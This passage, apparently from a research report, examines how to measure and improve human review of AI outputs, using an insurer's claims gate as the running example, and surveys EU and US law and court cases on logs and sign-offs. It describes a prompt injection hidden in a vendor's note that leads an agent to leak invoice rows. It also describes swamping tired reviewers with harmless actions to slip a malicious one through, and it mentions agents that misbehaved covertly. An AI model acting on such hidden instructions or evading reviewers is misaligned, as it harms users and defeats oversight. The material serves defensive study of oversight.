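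Even a reviewer with the original evidence may interpret it differently after seeing the model's answer. ScreenTrustCAD, another breast-screening study, avoided this by using AI as a third reader whose results the two radiologists could not see. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that an examination with a high AI score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. The researchers found this arrangement better than conventional reading. A handler who typed in the amount from the letter before seeing the model's figure would be similarly independent. A later section compares such designs.

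Review time is difficult to judge from logs. In the GitHub study, the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but Yu and colleagues think the requests were mostly waiting in a queue. Similarly, if the claims log shows that the handler approved the payment ten minutes after it appeared, the handler may have spent only one of those minutes reviewing it. In the eye-tracking experiment, median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more, so a tool that adds warnings may also add to the reviewer's work.

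Expertise helps, but not against every kind of error. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI findings reduced the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. That experiment tested false alarms, but the experienced mammogram readers did much worse when the tool missed something. Doctors trained in AI can also be misled. Sánchez cites a trial of 44 doctors in which those who received wrong advice from a language model reasoned less accurately than the others. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the trial could not show whether the course had helped.

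People may also lose skill once they depend on a tool. Sánchez describes a study of 19 endoscopists in Poland. In examinations done without AI, they found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before their clinics introduced it and 22.4% of the time afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in patients could explain part of the drop.

The effect of consequences for the reviewer is the least certain, because none of these studies compared reviewers who faced different penalties for the same mistake. The testers in Anthropic's experiment and the radiologists in the simulated one risked nothing by being wrong, while the MASAI radiologists were responsible for real patients. GitHub reviewers also work on real projects, but they still came to leave fewer comments. If an insurer traced wrong payments back to individual claims handlers,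 a handler might read more carefully or might refer more claims to a colleague.

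## Designing human review that can be measured

An approval is useful evidence only if approved payments are less likely to be wrong than payments nobody checked. The size of the difference depends on how often handlers stop wrong payments and how often they reject correct ones. The insurer can measure both rates and redesign the review to improve them.

### What an approval is worth

Let p be the share of proposals that are wrong, d the catch rate, and f the false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct proposals that the handler rejects. The chance that an approved proposal is wrong is:

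`P(wrong | approved) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]`

The numerator is the share of proposals that are wrong and approved, and the denominator is the share that are approved at all. Suppose the model gets 2% of amounts wrong and the handler rejects 3% of the correct ones. For 10,000 claims, the result depends heavily on the catch rate:

| | Catch rate 13.6% | Catch rate 75% |
|---|---|---|
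| Wrong amounts stopped | 27 | 150 |
| Wrong amounts approved | 173 | 50 |
| Correct amounts approved | 9,506 | 9,506 |
| Chance that an approved amount is wrong | 1.8% | 0.5% |

The lower catch rate comes from the testers in Anthropic's dangerous-command experiment. If the insurer's handlers caught errors at the same rate, their approval would reduce the chance of an error only from 2% to 1.8%.

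A catch rate means little without the false-rejection rate. A handler who rejected 13.6% of all claims at random would catch 13.6% of the wrong ones, the same share as the testers. The catch rate d would then equal the false-rejection rate f, the formula would give p, and an approval would be no evidence that a claim was right.

The share of wrong proposals matters just as much. In the earlier example, p was 27% (181 of 661) among the claims that the five automatic checks flagged. Even with a catch rate of 75%, about 9% of the flagged claims that a handler approved would be wrong. Only 0.2% of the claims that passed every check were wrong, without any review. An auditor who treated human approval as a sign of safety would wrongly conclude that the approved claims were safer than the unreviewed ones.

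### Estimating the catch rate with seeded errors

A seeded error is a known-wrong item that someone places in a review queue to measure the catch rate. The insurer could take 60 old claims with settled amounts, swap two digits in each proposed payment and mix the claims into a month's work. If the handlers stop 45 of them, the estimated catch rate is 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 63% to 84%. At an error share of 2%, this range means that 0.3% to 0.8% of approved amounts are wrong.

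Sixty seeds are enough to distinguish 75% from 13.6%, but too few to rank staff. If each of six handlers received ten seeds, the interval for one who stopped eight would run from 49% to 94%.

Other sectors already run tests with known answers. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray images, and clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are hidden from them. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies, although outside researchers have tested the automated monitors. They propose measuring the share of seeded flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers.

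The insurer could measure this by placing some seeds before the automatic checks, since seeds placed after the checks would measure only the handlers. A supervisor can estimate the false-rejection rate by rechecking the rejected claims and counting how many were correct.

The right answer for a real past case may be uncertain. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, suggests giving someone enough time and resources to evaluate such cases. The insurer can then compare the result with what reviewers catch under their normal workload.

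### How seeding can go wrong

The most immediate danger is that a handler approves a seed and the insurer pays it. Since each approval is bound to an exact payment, the insurer can prevent this by giving each seed an identifier that the payment system always blocks. The handler's screen must not reveal which identifiers belong to seeds.

Pistillo and colleagues caution that seeded tests also plausibly overstate how well reviewers detect errors in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test. Seeds make errors more common, too. Adding 60 to the claims that passed all five checks would raise the number of wrong amounts from 19 to 79. If rare errors are harder to notice, handlers would do better during the test than after it. Seeding a few errors all the time would avoid a sudden change in the error rate and might keep handlers more alert.

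The planted errors may be unlike the real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. All the reviewers missed the same seven errors, each of which was a deletion of information. An insurer that tested its reviewers only with swapped digits would not learn whether they catch omissions, such as a proposal that leaves out a refund the traveller has already received from the hotel.

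A single catch rate can also hide large differences between types of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), one AI reviewer found 53.3% of planted numerical errors but only 8.9% of planted citation errors. Human reviewers might show a similar gap between wrong amounts and wrong bank accounts, so the insurer needs to plant enough errors of each type to report separate catch rates.

If managers punish handlers for missed seeds, handlers may protect themselves by rejecting more correct claims, which is another reason to track the false-rejection rate. Managers also have an incentive to drop an embarrassing seed from the results or relabel a real mistake as a test. To prevent this, the insurer can hash the list of seeds, with a random value added, and give the hash to an outsider before the test begins.

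### Checking a random sample of approved payments

Random re-review avoids the problem of unrealistic errors because it uses real payments. A second person reads the original letter for a random sample of approved claims without seeing the first handler's figure. If this person finds no errors among k payments, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is:

`1 − 0.05^(1/k)`

Lijo (2026) uses this formula in *Counting the Bandages* to ask when people can stop checking a model's drafts. If 300 payments contain no errors, the formula gives a limit of 0.99%, so the insurer could claim an error rate of no more than about 1%. That would rule out the 1.8% implied by the testers' catch rate, because at that rate fewer than one in 200 such samples would be free of errors. The sample would be too small to confirm a rate of 0.5%. To bring the limit down to 0.2%, the insurer would need about 1,500 payments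 without an error.

The formula assumes that the second person misses nothing. If they catch only 75% of errors, the limit rises from about 1% to 1.3%. The sample also has to be random. Jarmak advises sampling more of the kinds of cases where the automatic monitor is likely to fail, then weighting the results to match the normal mix.

Re-review finds rare errors slowly. A sample of 300 claims that passed all five checks would contain a wrong amount only about half the time. Seeds provide more information about the handlers for the same effort, and re-review shows whether the insurer can trust that information for real claims.

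### Why more review can let more errors through

If the insurer finds errors in claims that nobody reviewed, an obvious response is to send more claims to the handlers. This works only while the handlers can keep up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability falls after a certain number of items:

`r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 · max(0, n − C))`

Here n is the number of items reviewed so far, and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 items, 60% of them at the 45th item, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

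Turan applied the formula to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to classify. An automatic guard scored each action for risk and either allowed it or sent it to the simulated reviewer. The best policy never sent everything:

| Capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
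| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan models reviewers without testing real ones. The harm from excessive review follows directly from the assumption that reviewers tire, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people. The formula also gives a fresh reviewer an error rate of zero, which is too low. Turan presents the general pattern as the result, not the percentages.

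The same model suggests how an attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker who hides one malicious action among 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. If it sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker uses about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster might try something similar by submitting many small, doubtful claims.

The insurer can work out its own break-even point without assuming a fatigue curve. If handlers catch 75% of the wrong amounts in the 661 flagged claims, they miss 45. Another 19 go out unreviewed, for a total of 64. If handlers reviewed all 10,000 claims, they would have to catch at least 68% of the wrong amounts to do as well. If they caught only 50%, 100 wrong amounts would go out, after fifteen times as many reviews.

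Some experimental evidence supports targeted review. Jarmak cites a study by Kale and colleagues (2025) in which sending only flagged cases to people improved the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The cases involved AI agents that misbehaved covertly, so the gain may differ for payments.

But targeting makes the insurer dependent on its flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of food-assistance payments in the United States. With perfect AI detection, 21 jurisdictions met the study's target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 did when ordinary reviews also continued. When the AI detected only 60% of the errors it could have found, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Ordinary review helps because it can find errors in cases the AI did not flag. This gives the insurer a reason to keep reviewing a random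 sample of unflagged claims.

### An experiment with four approval screens

The catch rate also depends on what the reviewer can see. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

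The researchers assigned 80 volunteers to one of four screens, 20 to each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
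| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last screen quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. After adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the full log, but this advantage is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. For violations that depended on several earlier steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each screen. Most of the overall improvement came from giving people the relevant information at all.

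Volunteers with more information also approved fewer harmless requests. If these rates applied to 10,000 claims, of which 2% were wrong, 1.2% of approved payments would be wrong with the plain prompt and 0.6% with the last screen. But handlers would reject about 1,390 of the 9,800 correct claims with the last screen, compared with about 820 with the plain prompt. The rates probably would not carry over, because the volunteers were unpaid and half the requests they saw were unsafe. Hossain and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory.

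For the traveller's claim, the equivalent screen would show the image of the letter beside the proposed payment and state any difference between the figures. The reviewer needs the image because that summary could be wrong, for instance if the software took both figures from the model's output. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but false summary could itself cause automation bias, and they have not yet tested how people respond to one.

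### Making errors quicker to find

Lijo offers a mathematical reason to put effort into the screen. In his model, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is `1 − e^(−V/κ)`, where κ is the average time needed to find an error that is there. A reviewer who wants to minimise total time, including the time that missed errors cost later, should check for this long:

`V = κ · ln(p / p₀)`, where `p₀ = κ / (c − R)`

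Here c is the number of minutes lost later to a missed error, and R is the time needed to repair an error caught during review. If the error share p is below p₀, checking takes more time than it saves.

Suppose a missed error costs the insurer 60 minutes and a caught one takes two minutes to fix. With an error share of 2%, the model gives these results:

| Average time to find an error | Best checking time | Catch rate | Claims still wrong |
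|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 25 seconds | 57% | 0.86% |
| 15 seconds | 23 seconds | 78% | 0.43% |

Halving the time it takes to find an error halves the number of errors that get through and slightly reduces the time the handler spends on each claim. If the reviewer knew the error share, a better extraction model would leave the same share of claims wrong after review until the error share fell below p₀, because the reviewer would check less as accuracy improved.

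The model also predicts that a handler who believes only 0.2% of claims are wrong will not check at all. Lijo found a similar effect in a small experiment with an AI reviewer rather than people. When he told the reviewer that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of its true value, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when he gave it the true rate. The insurer should therefore tell handlers the error share it has measured. This will help only if handlers care about the cost of missed errors, which they do not normally pay themselves.

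### Other ways to improve the review

Of the remaining options, asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the model's answer has the best direct evidence. Jarmak describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos in which 199 people worked with AI advice. Measures that forced them to think before accepting the advice reduced overreliance, though not entirely, while explanations did not reduce it. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the most effective measures the worst ratings, so an insurer that chose its review screens by staff satisfaction would probably reject the ones that work best.

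A claims handler reads the letter, types "1480", and only then sees the model's figure. Code compares the two, so the handler no longer has to notice the difference. Handlers will defeat the purpose if they can look up the model's figure elsewhere and copy it.

The benefits of a second reader are less certain. If two handlers each caught 75% of errors independently, together they would catch 94%, but if they missed the same errors, the second would add nothing. In Litvak's test, the best AI reviewer caught 71 planted errors and all the reviewers together caught 93, so they evidently missed different ones. In Anthropic's experiment, however, the testers and the classifier together stopped barely more commands than the classifier alone. Neither result comes from pairs of human reviewers. The insurer can measure how often its own handlers miss the same errors by giving both members of a pair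 the same seeds.

Workload limits have plausible but indirect support. The studies of code review described earlier suggest that reviewers comment less as requests pile up. Jarmak also cites an experiment in pathology by Rosbach and colleagues (2024), in which time pressure made errors from automation bias more severe but no more frequent. Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. When the queue exceeds that limit, the software should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They do not propose a number, but the insurer could find one by comparing the share of seeds that handlers catch on quiet and busy days.

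The case for giving reviewers the authority and time to reject rests mostly on logic. If a handler notices a wrong amount but cannot stop the payment, the effective catch rate is zero. Jarmak describes a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024) with four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers must be able to change the outcome, see the relevant evidence, decide without being pushed towards one answer, and intend to do the job. The framework has no empirical validation.

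Jarmak also cites Green, who in 2022 compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people use computers and concluded that people generally could not perform the oversight these policies required. In *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recommends giving reviewers manageable caseloads and independence, and logging each override with the reason for it. Such a log might also reveal pressure to approve, for example if one team's rejections stopped after its manager received a productivity target.

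Rotating handlers between tasks has the weakest support. Yu and colleagues found that people on GitHub approved more of the agents' code as they gained experience, but did not test whether a break reversed the trend. Rotation also makes handlers less familiar with the claims. The insurer can easily test rotation by comparing how many seeds handlers catch in their first and third hours, or before and after a week on other work. As a related measure, Reid and colleagues suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people so that they keep their skills.

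### The insurer's gate, redesigned

A redesigned gate would work as follows:

1. The five automatic checks run on every claim, and code also compares the model's amount with one that the traveller typed into a web form.
2. If any check fails, the claim goes to a handler, who sees the letter and types the amount before the model's figure appears.
3. If the handler approves the claim, a second handler does the same without seeing the first one's entry.
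4. Each month, handlers receive about 60 seeded errors, and someone re-reviews a random sample of 300 payments, including some that no handler saw.

The table shows the expected results for 10,000 claims with 200 wrong amounts. It assumes that a handler catches 13.6% of errors on the old screen and 75% on the new one, and rejects 3% of correct claims on either. It also assumes that the second handler catches only half of the errors the first one misses, because a bad scan can mislead them both. The web-form comparison catches 90% of the errors that reach it, as in the earlier example, and wrongly flags 1% of correct claims.

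| Gate | Reviews | Correct claims rejected | Wrong amounts paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old screen, all claims | 10,000 | 294 | 173 |
| Five checks, then one handler | 661 | 14 | 64 |
| Web-form comparison added | 771 | 17 | 51 |
| Second handler added | 1,376 | 34 | 27 |

The full design reduces wrong payments by 84% and needs about a seventh as many reviews, although each review takes longer. The web form stops 17 of the 19 errors that the other checks miss, but wrong payments fall by only 13 because handlers approve a quarter of the wrong amounts they receive. At that point, improving the handlers' catch rate helps more than adding another check.

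These figures depend on the assumed catch rate. Across the Wilson interval from the 60 seeds, the gate with five checks and one handler would let through between 48 and 86 wrong amounts. If handlers caught only 13.6% of the errors in flagged claims, it would let through 175, slightly more than the old gate. The checks only send doubtful claims to a person, so they prevent few errors if that person approves nearly everything.

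Requiring the handler to type the amount reduces this risk, because the software can refuse any payment that differs from the entry. In the traveller's case, a handler who typed 1,480 could not have approved 1,840 without changing the entry. If the handler had typed 1,840, the log would contain evidence that they had misread the letter or copied the figure from somewhere else, which a click alone would not have provided.

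## Legal duties on logs and human review, and sign-offs that were challenged

The insurer could adopt the redesigned gate voluntarily, but few laws would require it. European and American rules require some organisations to keep logs or to put a person in charge of a decision, but the rules are much less specific about what the log has to prove or how well the person has to review. Courts have had to consider the quality of review when people who lost money or work argued that nobody had really reviewed their case.

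### Logs under the EU AI Act

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. A provider develops such a system and sells it under its own name, and a deployer uses it. In the travel case, the vendor would be the provider and the insurer the deployer. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, while Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The only insurance uses in Annex III are risk assessment and pricing for life and health cover, so the duties below probably wouldn't apply to software that pays travel claims. They are still a useful benchmark, because a health insurer's pricing tool would have to meet them.

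The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, or the deployer's own monitoring. The article lists minimum fields for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. These systems must log the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

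For every other system, the provider works out which events serve those purposes. If Article 12 applied to the travel claim, it would not expressly require the log to contain the amount, a rejected first proposal or an image of the handler's screen. It also doesn't require a hash chain or a second record written by someone other than the vendor. Zhao points out that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

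*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues for a stricter reading. It says that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is sensible advice for the insurer, whose dispute is largely about what the handler saw. It is less well supported as a reading of the law, because the only human involvement that Article 12 expressly requires in a log is the verification of biometric matches.

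Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces in full. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Both articles require a retention period suited to the system's purpose, so six months will sometimes be too short. Other laws may set a different period. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the documents those rules already require.

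If a dispute began in the seventh month, the logs could therefore already be gone, and the vendor and the insurer would have to argue about whether six months had been an appropriate period. Both duties also cover only logs under the party's own control, and the model provider's copy of the output may be outside the control of both the vendor and the insurer.

A change to Article 25 may help with this. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers of models and tools must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A breach can now lead to a fine. The article does not mention stored model outputs, so a vendor that wants them should name them in the contract.

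### What the Act expects of human overseers

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice anomalies, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

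Article 26 of the Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A handler who could not reject a payment would lack the necessary authority. It is harder to tell when a heavy caseload leaves a handler without the necessary support, because the Act sets no maximum caseload, minimum reading time or catch rate. Two insurers might produce the same paperwork even if handlers stopped 13.6% of wrong payments at one and 75% at the other.

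The most specific rule again concerns remote biometric identification. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for police, migration and border control. The article does not require a test of whether these people tend to miss the same errors.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the way Article 14 divides responsibility. The provider must enable awareness of automation bias, but much of that bias comes from the design of the work and its setting. In the travel case, the vendor could put a warning on the screen, but the insurer decides how many claims each handler reviews in a day. The paper also argues that a duty of awareness would be difficult to enforce. It is far easier for an inspector to check that a warning exists than to check whether a handler had it in mind at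 9:20 on a particular morning. The earlier trial of doctors trained in AI also suggests that awareness may not be enough.

The July amendments also softened the rule on staff training. Article 4 now requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

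The duties on high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs without justification.

A system that a provider lawfully put on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model of system, so it also applies to copies sold later. For example, if a vendor first sold a pricing tool in 2027 and has not changed its design since, a health insurer could buy a copy in 2029 that the logging duties have never covered. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and whether the exemption continues may depend on whether authorities treat that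 as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. When the EU formally recognises one as a "harmonised" standard, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Two standards on logging are in progress:

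- ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence*, numbered 24970, is an international standard that describes logging capabilities, requirements and a common model for the information in event logs. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that it had just reached its final draft.
- prEN 18229-1 is the European counterpart, which CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) sets out in draft. National standards bodies received it for comment in May, and CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry for *prEN 18229-1* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date.

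If the European draft keeps to that schedule, providers will have about six months to apply it before the Annex III duties begin. VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging* says the EU standard is meant to be harmonised, but the catalogue still lists it as "Not Harmonized".

The draft goes further than Article 12 in some respects, with clauses on storage, retention, log protection, privacy and reassessing over time which events to log. Its introduction describes requirements for how a provider determines exactly which events to record, so the provider apparently still makes that choice and would have to justify it through risk management. A companion part covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards body, was taking comments on that part until 7 October 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Neither this draft nor the internet drafts described earlier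 give an insurer fixed fields to use today.

### Rules for medicines and securities

Older rules for particular industries are stricter about records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued 21 CFR Part 11 in 1997 for electronic records and signatures that companies use to meet the agency's requirements. It requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete a record. A change must not obscure the earlier version, and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the record it describes.

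Part 11 also contains one of the few legal rules that address non-repudiation directly. Companies need controls to ensure that a signer "cannot readily repudiate" a signed record as not genuine. Several requirements support this:

- Each electronic signature belongs to one person, and nobody may reuse or reassign it.
- The signed record displays the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval.
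- A link between signature and record prevents anyone from moving the signature to another record by ordinary means.
- Written policies hold people accountable for actions under their signatures.

The shared `claims-service` account would fail the first of these requirements. Under the others, the handler's signature would stay attached to a record that contained 1,840 euros, and the record would show that the signature meant approval. The handler could still say they had missed the error, because Part 11 sets no standard for how carefully someone reads before signing. Part 11's "readily" is also a weaker standard than the "irrefutable evidence" in NIST's control AU-10.

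The audit trail must record events "independently", which means independently of the operator, but the company still runs the system that writes it. The rule refers to operator entries and actions, so it is not clear that it covers a model's discarded first answer. In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and use discretion in enforcing several requirements, including the one on audit trails, although its underlying record-keeping rules continued to apply.

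The EU's draft Annex 22, which the European Commission published for comment in July 2025, covers AI in the manufacture of medicines. For critical uses, it would allow only models that do not change during use and that always give the same output for the same input. Under the draft, large language models should not be used for critical tasks. The insurer's extraction model would not meet this requirement, no matter how good its logs were.

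The draft is stricter about reviewers than the AI Act. If a manufacturer wants to test a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it would have to monitor that person's training and performance, as for any other manual process, and keep records of the review. Depending on the risk, someone might have to check every output. Seeding errors among the outputs would be one way to monitor a reviewer's performance, though the draft does not prescribe it.

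Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers the records of broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or themselves. For many years it required firms to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Since amendments in 2022, a firm may instead keep a complete time-stamped audit trail that shows every modification and deletion, identifies the person responsible where applicable, and allows the firm to recreate the original record. Firms usually have to keep records for three or six years, depending on the type of record.

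The rule also gives regulators a way to get a firm's records if the firm refuses to cooperate. Someone other than the firm's ordinary record-keepers must undertake to provide them, and since 2022 this can be a senior executive of the firm instead of an outside party. Either person has access to the firm's own records and does not write a second set. If a broker-dealer's software never recorded a rejected proposal, storage that complies with Rule 17a-4 would preserve the incomplete history for years.

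| Rule | Level of detail in the log | Independence of the record | Quality of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Fields fixed only for remote biometric identification | None required | Competent overseers with authority; no measured standard |
| 21 CFR Part 11 | Operator actions that create, change or delete a record | From the operator, not from the company | Meaning of the signature stated; no measured standard |
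| Draft Annex 22 | Records of human review in some cases | None required | Reviewer's performance monitored in some cases |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Every modification and deletion of a stored record | Separate person able to provide access | Outside the rule |

### SCHUFA and the decision behind the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the automated decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then usually demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. An organisation can avoid the article by having a person decide, so whether it applies depends largely on what that person does.

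In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit information company. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in people's protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have to.

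The German court still had to decide whether national law permitted the scoring, so the ruling did not establish that SCHUFA had broken the law. But a vendor can no longer assume that its software falls outside Article 22 just because someone at the customer's office clicks to approve the output. If the insurer's model proposed rejecting claims and handlers followed it nearly every time, a traveller could argue that the proposal was the decision.

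A high approval rate alone would not settle the point, since careful reviewers can have one too. The insurer would have a stronger case if it could show what share of deliberately planted errors its handlers caught, and give examples of claims they had changed. Whether an ordinary travel claim affects someone "significantly" enough for Article 22 is a separate question, and an overpayment of 360 euros almost certainly does not.

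In February 2025, the Court of Justice extended what a company has to explain. In a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, it ruled that the person is entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, and that a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might help to say how far different personal data would have changed the result, which resembles the one-input experiments described earlier.

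### The Uber drivers and a symbolic review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the quality of a human review more directly in April 2023. Drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost access to Uber's app after its systems flagged signs of fraud. Uber said its risk team had investigated, and that two team members had to agree before it deactivated an account. A lower court had accepted this in 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

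The Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown that the human involvement was much more than a purely symbolic act. The drivers could not give their side to the people who supposedly made the decisions. European data protection authorities apply a similar test in their guidelines on automated decisions. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

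The court made this finding after hearing both sides, which makes the judgment more useful to the insurer than any of the American cases below. The court was not satisfied by a procedure with two reviewers without evidence of what they had done. Uber was best placed to supply that evidence because it held the records of the investigations. A log containing only "approve" would leave the insurer in a similar position. The insurer would have evidence of the review if it kept a record of the letter shown on screen, the amount the handler entered themselves and any enquiry to the traveller.

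The court ordered Uber to give the drivers information about the automated decisions. Later in 2023, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had not fully complied and owed 584,000 euros in penalties.

### Bulk denials at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system used by the large American health insurer Cigna. The software checks whether a patient's diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for a test or procedure. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor for denial. According to internal documents that ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

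A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors could submit 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds. The average of 1.2 seconds per claim may therefore overstate how much review took place, because a doctor who denies 50 claims with one click doesn't look at each for 1.2 seconds. The review log also became evidence against the doctors' employer, Cigna.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx uses simple sorting technology rather than AI, that it applies to low-cost tests and procedures, and that the review happens after treatment, so it does not deny anyone care. Whether PxDx counts as AI probably makes little difference to the value of the sign-off. A patient entitled to a doctor's judgment under state law or an insurance policy has the same complaint whether the software uses a neural network or a table of codes.

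Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. At that stage, a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim, so the ruling did not determine whether Cigna's doctors had reviewed the files.

### Predicted recovery times at UnitedHealth

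Families of patients sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota in November 2023 over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to override doctors and end payment for nursing care too early. The health news site STAT had reported that managers pressed staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, staff were formally allowed to depart from the prediction but had a strong reason to follow it.

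UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The company describes the program as a guide for informing families and care providers about the help a patient may need, and says that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

The complaint also alleges that the program has an error rate of more than 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials are reversed. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and at least 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. If the figures are correct, they are better evidence that the original review missed errors that a later reviewer could see.

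In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them, but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to go ahead. UnitedHealth had said in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so a court could examine whether the company had followed those terms. As in the Cigna case, the judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

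The contract claim resembles the auditable claims that Zhao describes. UnitedHealth had stated in writing who would decide, and patients now want the records that would show whether this was true. An insurer that advertises "a trained handler reviews every claim" should expect someone to ask what the review involved.

### California's statutes

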